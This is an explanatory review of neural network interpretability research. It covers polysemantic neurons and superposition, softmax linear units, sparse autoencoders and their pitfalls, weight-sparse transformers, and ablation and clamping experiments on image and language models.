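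The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, but its coordinates are not quite interchangeable in practice. Caples and Neuhaus, writing on the forum LessWrong, note that some coordinates are much larger than others, which the transformer's mathematics does not predict. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier ruled out several other causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. This would explain why some coordinates stand out, but it gives no reason to expect them to match concepts.

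Baeumel et al. and Bolukbasi et al. both studied activations that have no privileged basis, so their discouraging results are weak evidence about the wide inner layer.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated the channels of AlexNet, the new channels mixed concepts, although the layer had gained no new concepts. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons appear even in models with spare capacity. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore does not measure superposition.

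### The same problem in convolutional networks

GoogLeNet has a channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and ResNet50 has one that responds to burritos and dogs. Both networks apply a nonlinearity to each channel separately, as a transformer does in its feed-forward layers. Superposition alone can therefore explain why transformers are harder to read only if transformers have more of it than convolutional networks do.

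The input and the task, rather than the architecture, may be responsible for polysemantic neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes these neurons as especially common in language models. Text could plausibly be the cause, because a language model has to keep track of many names, phrases and facts that each appear very rarely, and superposition can store rare features with little interference. If so, a convolutional network trained on text might have the same trouble. But the amount of superposition also seems to vary within one architecture. Colin and colleagues cite an earlier study of convolutional networks in which its effect differed from model to model.

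### Building a transformer with clearer neurons

If the nonlinearity helps to align concepts with neurons, a different one might align more of them. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual function in the feed-forward layer with the softmax linear unit:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The layer multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight across all the layer's neurons, so large values suppress small ones. A concept stored in one of four neurons, as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, comes out at about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$. A concept of the same length spread over all four, as $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, shrinks to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, a quarter of its original length.

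On its own, the new function made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the function, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, restored the lost performance. The researchers then trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion weights, and compared them with ordinary transformers. Three of the researchers judged 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

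The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% at 64 layers. Larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer to understand, or the method may work less well at that size. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but without the new function scored about halfway between the two designs.

The normalisation also restores concepts spread across many neurons, because it enlarges the small values that the softmax had suppressed. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated weak activations after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind. Elhage and colleagues also later became more pessimistic about their rating method, because it covered only the strongest activations. The 60% figure is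 therefore best read as the share of neurons with a clear main theme.

The loss and recovery of performance are moderate evidence for superposition, because the model did worse when it could hardly use concepts spread across neurons and recovered when it could use them again. But a new activation function can hurt training for other reasons, and Elhage and colleagues originally added the normalisation to fix such problems.

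The clearer neurons also suggested that the layers follow an order similar to the one described earlier. In the early layers, three neurons responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. A final-layer neuron fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model spell out "stragglers".

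### Sparse autoencoders

Other researchers leave the model as it is and look for the directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In the notation of Shi and colleagues,

$$z = \max(0,\; Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $D$ is its direction. There are usually many more latents than numbers in $h$. Training adjusts $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise

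$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most latents at zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

Five latents are enough to undo the mixing in the pentagon. Let each row of $U$ be one of the five directions multiplied by 1.45, let each entry of $b$ be −0.45, and let the columns of $D$ be the directions themselves. A text about dogs then gives 1 for the dog latent and 0 for the others, and the reconstruction is exact. A text about dogs and chess still activates only the France latent, because that information was lost before it reached the autoencoder.

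*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped make the method popular. Latents have since done better than neurons in several comparisons. People rated latents as clearer than neurons in every layer of vision transformers. In SAEBench, a set of tests that Shi and colleagues describe, latents did better than neurons at detecting named concepts with a few units and at matching descriptions written by a language model. The methods for exciting neurons also work on latents, as Cardoso and colleagues showed with synthesised texts.

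### How much of a latent comes from the training recipe?

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active latents, and the latents that do this best may not match concepts. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both are active whenever "short" appears, so the penalty counts 2. If the direction of the "short" latent also includes the direction for S, the S latent can be inactive on "short", which lowers the count to 1 without changing the reconstruction.

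Chanin and others found a case of this, called absorption, in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for that word carried the information about its first letter instead. The top examples for the S latent would not reveal the gap, since they do begin with S.

A larger autoencoder may also split one latent into several narrower ones, some of which may reflect finer concepts in the model. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar with neurons, where a small model had a single neuron for hexadecimal text and a larger one had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. But latents can also split when there is no finer structure to find. Makelov and others constructed data with only two underlying features, each a round cloud of points. An autoencoder with 1,000 random latents scored better on error and sparsity combined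 than the best one with two latents.

The researcher chooses the number of latents, which matters for anyone who wants to list the concepts in a layer. Leask and others trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a first one. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents but explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. Many apparently basic latents may therefore be combinations of others. The latents also depend on the random starting values, although Shi and colleagues cite studies in which the spaces spanned by groups of latents were more stable than the individual directions.

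### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and others fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The formula gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. It levels off at 18.6%, but this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

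Some of what the readable latents fail to reconstruct affects the model's behaviour. Marks and others traced how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, treating the reconstruction errors as extra units. Removing these error units from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the latents alone were not enough for it to work properly.

The share of variance is also a poor guide to what affects the model's output. Braun and others found an autoencoder that used 593 latents for the area around one direction with very high variance. Disrupting that direction hardly changed the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder they trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations used only two latents for that area.

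### Plausible latents from random directions

The most worrying objection is that latents may look meaningful even when the autoencoder has learned little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values or could barely move away from them. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Mostly random directions |
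|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Another of its experiments used artificial data, built by combining 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the 3,200 directions. Other designs did much better on the same data, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the latents are the right ones.

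A related control changes the transformer instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from a random transformer, which has learned nothing, receive scores similar to those from a trained one. If so, a high score does not show that the latents reflect anything the network has learned.

These controls cast more doubt on the scores than on the latents. The altered autoencoders still had some trained parts, which could pick out useful mixtures from random directions. In one harder test, Karvonen and others trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves, and used the latents to reconstruct the board position. The best score was 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a transformer with random weights. The latents had therefore captured something the model had learned, though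 simple probes trained on the same activations scored higher, at 0.98.

### The case for returning to neurons

Neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and do not change with the researcher's settings. The main argument against using neurons has been that a model seems to need far more of them than latents to perform a task. In the work on singular and plural verbs, about 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

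Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons usually looked in the wrong place. Earlier work had used the narrow output of the feed-forward layer, which has no privileged basis, instead of the wide inner layer. They repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" and not "do". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all others to their average. The score for the remaining set $C$, called a circuit, is its faithfulness:

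$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 0 for $\varnothing$ and 3.6 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9.

Circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores. A smaller gap remained between neurons and latents, but it closed when the researchers estimated each unit's effect more accurately. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the preference for the correct verb.

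The choice of site may also explain a result for vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* built circuits for image classes in a supervised network, and their faithfulness averaged 94% with latents and 61% with neurons. The neurons were presumably single coordinates of the residual stream, as in the ratings from the same work. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the inner neurons of a vision transformer.

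The neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to read, because a neuron that is essential for choosing "does" can also respond to dozens of unrelated things in other texts. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into sensible groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital, but they are a hand-picked tenth of the circuit and so are little evidence about the rest. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily. Their results remove one argument for preferring latents but do not show that neurons are as clear as latents.

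### Training with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training instead, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every step. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits for these tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

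One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron was positive for both single and double opening marks, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The complete circuit had nine connections. Some of its units kept a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not.

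This is good evidence that neither attention nor text forces a network to have unreadable neurons, since these models use both. But the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks in code, and the researchers chose the circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity. Gao and colleagues also describe the models as very inefficient to train and run, and could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains single connections, and finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary transformer.

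Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few experts, may give some of the same benefit without special training. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that these models would have less superposition. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that their neurons respond to fewer unrelated things, which fits this prediction but is not a direct measure of superposition.

### Comparing layers with latents

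Reading latents instead of neurons also changes what a comparison between layers means. A layer's neurons are part of the network, but its latents come from an autoencoder that researchers usually train for that layer alone. Latent 500 in layer 5 therefore has no connection with latent 500 in layer 6. If the autoencoder for layer 5 has one latent for "dog" and the one for layer 6 splits it into 20 breeds, the number of object latents rises by 19, although the network may represent dogs in the same way in both layers.

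The residual stream is a further complication because it keeps each block's output until a later block cancels it. A latent found in layer 8 may therefore represent something the network computed in layer 2, and the separate autoencoders will then learn the same direction repeatedly. The progression from colours to objects in vision transformers is based on such latents, so it shows what information is present at each depth. It may look like the progression across GoogLeNet's channels, but those channels, like feed-forward neurons, show what their layer has just computed.

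One remedy is to train a single set of latents for several layers at once. Lindsey and others did this in 2024 with what they call a crosscoder, in which one latent can have a different direction in each layer. In an 18-layer model, it reconstructed the activations better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, but for large autoencoders it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same accuracy. Many of its latents were present in most layers, and some changed direction gradually from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues note that the network may build such a feature jointly over several layers, or may form it early and only strengthen it later. If the network builds the feature jointly, no single layer can be said to detect the concept.

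## What happens when a neuron is forced on or off?

Researchers usually name neurons and latents after the inputs that excite them. Such a name doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the activation, so they also ablate neurons or clamp them at a chosen value.

### A dog neuron that the network can do without

Ablation tests whether the network needs a neuron for a particular output. Clamping, usually at a high value, tests whether the neuron can produce the output without the input that normally excites it.

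Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The network computes its dog score as $\min(1, A + B)$ and outputs "dog" if the score is above 0.5.

| Picture | Intervention | A | B | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | Clamp A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

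Neuron A fires for every dog, but ablating it does not change the output because neuron B carries the same information. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Clamping A on makes the network answer "dog" for a cat, so A influences the output even though the network can recognise dogs without it.

Whether an ablation appears to have an effect also depends on what is measured. If the dog score were simply $A + B$, ablating A would lower it from 2 to 1, but the answer would still be "dog", so a study that only counts correct answers would miss the drop.

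### Do units that respond to one class matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers to see whether the most selective ones mattered most. They measured selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

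A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In an 11-layer convolutional network it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that activation maximisation may therefore mislead researchers about how networks work.

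Earlier work had measured the effect on all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

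For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, turning off that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Choosing the largest drop among 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, because each class had only 200 test photographs. But the affected classes matched what activated the channels, which chance would not explain. Turning off more selective channels also tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-affected class, so both groups' results can be right.

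*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether networks need to learn class-selective units, which ablation cannot show, by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training. Reducing selectivity raised a ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, by more than two percentage points. A ResNet20 trained on another dataset lost only about two points when average selectivity was close to zero. Increasing selectivity made all the networks less accurate. Networks can therefore classify images well without class-selective units, but a network trained normally may still rely on the ones it has.

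A neuron can also detect a nameable concept and still have low class selectivity. A snow detector, for example, might respond to ski resorts, glaciers and mountain villages. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not test this kind of unit.

### Removing snow and mountains from a classifier

Bau and colleagues tested such units in the VGG-16 scene classifier that had developed an airplane channel without airplane labels. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. The four most important channels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

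The table shows how accurately the network then distinguished ski resorts from other scenes (guessing gives 50%) and how often it classified scenes correctly among all 365 categories.

| Channels in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
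| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top 20 channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, averaged across all classes. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training photographs and measured accuracy on different ones, so the drops are not an artifact of how the channels were selected.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on a small group of channels for each class. It is less direct evidence that the channels detect what their names describe, because Bau and colleagues chose them by their effect on classification. Removing a channel that responds to any smooth white surface could impair recognition of ski resorts just as much as removing a true snow detector.

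### Adding doors to a generated church

In an image generator, a unit's effect is visible in the picture. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and its units are active before that image exists, so they help produce objects rather than detect them. *GAN Dissection* (2018) introduced the experiment of forcing these units on and off and measuring how many pixels of an object appear or disappear.

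Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment on a generator trained on photographs of churches. They turned off the 20 channels in one layer that best matched trees, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other channels must also help draw trees.

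They also forced 20 door channels on at chosen positions. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the building, but in the sky or on a tree it almost never produced one. The channels' effect therefore depends on what the generator produces around that position, and "door" is an incomplete description of what they do. Each channel was set to a high value that it naturally exceeds at 1% of positions, but having all 20 active in the sky may be a combination that never occurs without forcing.

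### Strong activation and strong effect

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives more reason to separate evidence of what activates a unit from evidence of its effect. It compared the most active features in a vision transformer with those that contributed most to the classification. In late layers the two groups diverged, and the most active features even worked against the correct class. A picture of what excites a late unit could therefore suggest the opposite of its effect.

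Ablation cannot confirm a description of what a neuron responds to. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test a proposed description by generating new images from it and checking whether they excite the neuron. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the photographs that activated it most strongly suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from "curly dense coat" activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards".

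For a ResNet-50, the method's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead arises because the method discards descriptions that fail the check and neurons without a clear preference. The check does not test whether the network uses the neuron, so it complements ablation but cannot replace it.

### Neurons that seem to store facts

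Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the feed-forward neurons that BERT needs to complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each neuron a score:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at $w$. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to normal, so it equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If the probability is 0.5 at the normal activation and 0.4 at zero, the score is 0.1.

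Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, which would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose the most active neurons instead, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

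The 29% partly follows from the score, which already measures the effect of setting one neuron to zero. Sentences from the web provide a more independent test. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 for sentences containing both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 for sentences the researchers had collected for Ireland alone. But the blank replaced "Dublin" in the first kind of sentence and a random word in the second, so the neurons may have responded partly to a missing place name.

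In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of such words, much as with facts, but in both cases the top answer seldom changed. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

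The grammar result alone does not refute the idea of knowledge neurons, since a network could store both facts and grammar in the same layers. The stronger objection is that edits can fail when the wording changes. If a model stores a fact about dentists and toothache, an edit to that fact should also apply to "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues found that a related method, which edits the feed-forward weights instead of the activations, failed such tests.

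### Twelve neurons and The Lion King

In 2026 the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B while the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead. Yavuz (2026) describes this demonstration in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* and asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

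Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. The model has to identify Simba from the film, then Scar from Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 feed-forward neurons and patched them, replacing their activations at the last token with those from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". This made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

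A group of 12 neurons has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each do this. A name such as "the Simba neurons" would therefore not identify a unique group.

The effects carried over well to rephrased questions, unlike the edits that Niu and colleagues tested, but were much weaker on questions about other subjects. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question, which contained no information about Simba, also made the right answer much less likely. These results come from groups selected for their effect in models of up to 1.7 billion weights, so they do not show how Goodfire's 18 neurons work.

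### When later layers compensate

In the dog example, the second neuron was already active before the ablation. A network can also respond to the ablation itself. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and others removed one attention layer from a language model and found that a later layer changed its output to make up for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Other researchers had already found backup attention heads that take over when the main heads are missing.

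Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading token, which may be one way that ablation understates a component's contribution. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the correct token's score, a late layer subtracts 2, and everything else adds 5, for a total of 6. Without the attention layer, the token has a smaller lead, so the late layer might subtract only 0.5. The total falls to 4.5, so the attention layer appears to have contributed 1.5 instead of 3.

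McGrath's group saw the effect even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Training with missing units therefore cannot fully explain the effect.

Redundancy within a layer can hide an effect even more completely. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a modified feed-forward layer, in which one unit distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from words with content. Ablating the unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in the probability of a token. The paper attributes this to other units that carry the same feature, but the effect would be just as small if the model didn't use the unit. Only ablating a direction across all the units that carry the feature, as the paper recommends, can distinguish the two explanations.

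### Five neurons in LLaVA-1.5

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, both ablated and clamped neurons in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They trained a probe on the model's last layer to predict whether an answer would be right, then selected the five neurons with the most influence on the probe. These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream rather than units inside a feed-forward layer.

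Ablating any one of the five neurons, or clamping it at 100 or −100, changed accuracy on 200 questions by at most 0.5 percentage points, or one answer. Ablating all five lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% overall, and from 100% to 91.7% on questions about identifying objects. Ablating five random neurons had no effect.

The evidence that these five neurons matter is weak, because the 8.3-point drop on object questions may represent only a few answers. Mann and colleagues don't report how many object questions there were, but the overall fall of two points is a net loss of four answers. If no other type of question improved, the object figure must come from one more wrong answer in 12, two in 24, three in 36 or four in 48. Even if exactly four answers changed and all became wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. A caption in the paper also gives an average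 drop of 30.1% for single neurons, which contradicts the paper's text and table.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect moderate and describes the neurons as contributors. Both papers contrast LLaVA with two similar models that seem far more robust. Zeroing 1,000 of the 2,048 coordinates in one layer of PaliGemma lowered accuracy from 97% to 96% on 100 questions. In Qwen2-VL, zeroing 2,000 of 3,584 coordinates raised accuracy slightly, from 55% to 57%.

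Both papers attribute the contrast to architecture, but the position of the layer could also explain it. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL had more layers after the damaged one, which could compensate, while LLaVA's damaged neurons were in the last layer. The difference was also only a few answers, so it may not be real.

### Clamping a latent in Claude

In the best-known clamping experiment, from 2024, Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic used a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. They held the latent at ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model then described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

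Clamping a latent with direction $d$ from its present activation $z$ to a value $c$ changes the residual stream $h$ to

$$h' = h + (c - z)\,d$$

This shifts many coordinates at once, so a copy of the same information in one other coordinate cannot easily mask the effect. The experiment is good evidence that the direction can steer the model towards the bridge, but weaker evidence about the latent's ordinary role, because no normal text had produced a value nearly as high.

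Successful steering also doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. In the control experiments described earlier, autoencoders with mostly random directions did as well as normal ones at changing one fact without changing others.

### Is zero a neutral value?

Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero is meant to remove its information, but zero can be an unusual value for that neuron. Yavuz shows this with 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions.

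But when Yavuz gave the neurons their values from *other* capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model evidently depends on this steady signal, but there is no sign that the signal contains anything about Paris or Stockholm. A comparison with random neurons could not have distinguished a steady signal from information about a particular capital.

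In a convolutional network, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their average activations did more damage than setting them to zero. One likely reason is that many channels are inactive for most pictures. A channel with an activation of 10 for one picture in ten and 0 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on another input avoids values the neuron never takes, but it can still create unnatural combinations with the unchanged activations of other neurons.

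High clamped values can activate connections that the network never normally uses. Suppose a dog neuron's natural activation $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and a later neuron computes $\max(0,\; a - 5)$. The later neuron stays at zero for every real picture. Clamping the dog neuron at 10 raises the later neuron to 5, but any effect this has on the output doesn't show how the network handles dogs. The hidden components that Geirhos and colleagues built into a ResNet-50 similarly became active only above the highest natural activation. Trying several values within the natural range and checking whether the effect grows steadily would guard against this.

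### An effect is not a meaning

The classes that an intervention affects don't show what the neuron detects, even with natural values. In the 2018 ablation experiments with AlexNet, removing one channel made the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Someone who had tested only vehicles might have called it a vehicle detector. The photographs that activated it showed trade signs on a white background, which would explain all three.

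When a channel has several unrelated meanings, a partial test can make one of them look like the only one. Ablating GoogLeNet's channel for cats, foxes and cars might lower the cat scores on pictures of cats, and clamping it on other pictures might raise them. Both results would support the name "cat detector" without showing that the channel also responds to cars. To find the other meanings, the experimenter has to measure the effect on every class and compare the affected classes with a broad sample of the inputs that activate the channel.
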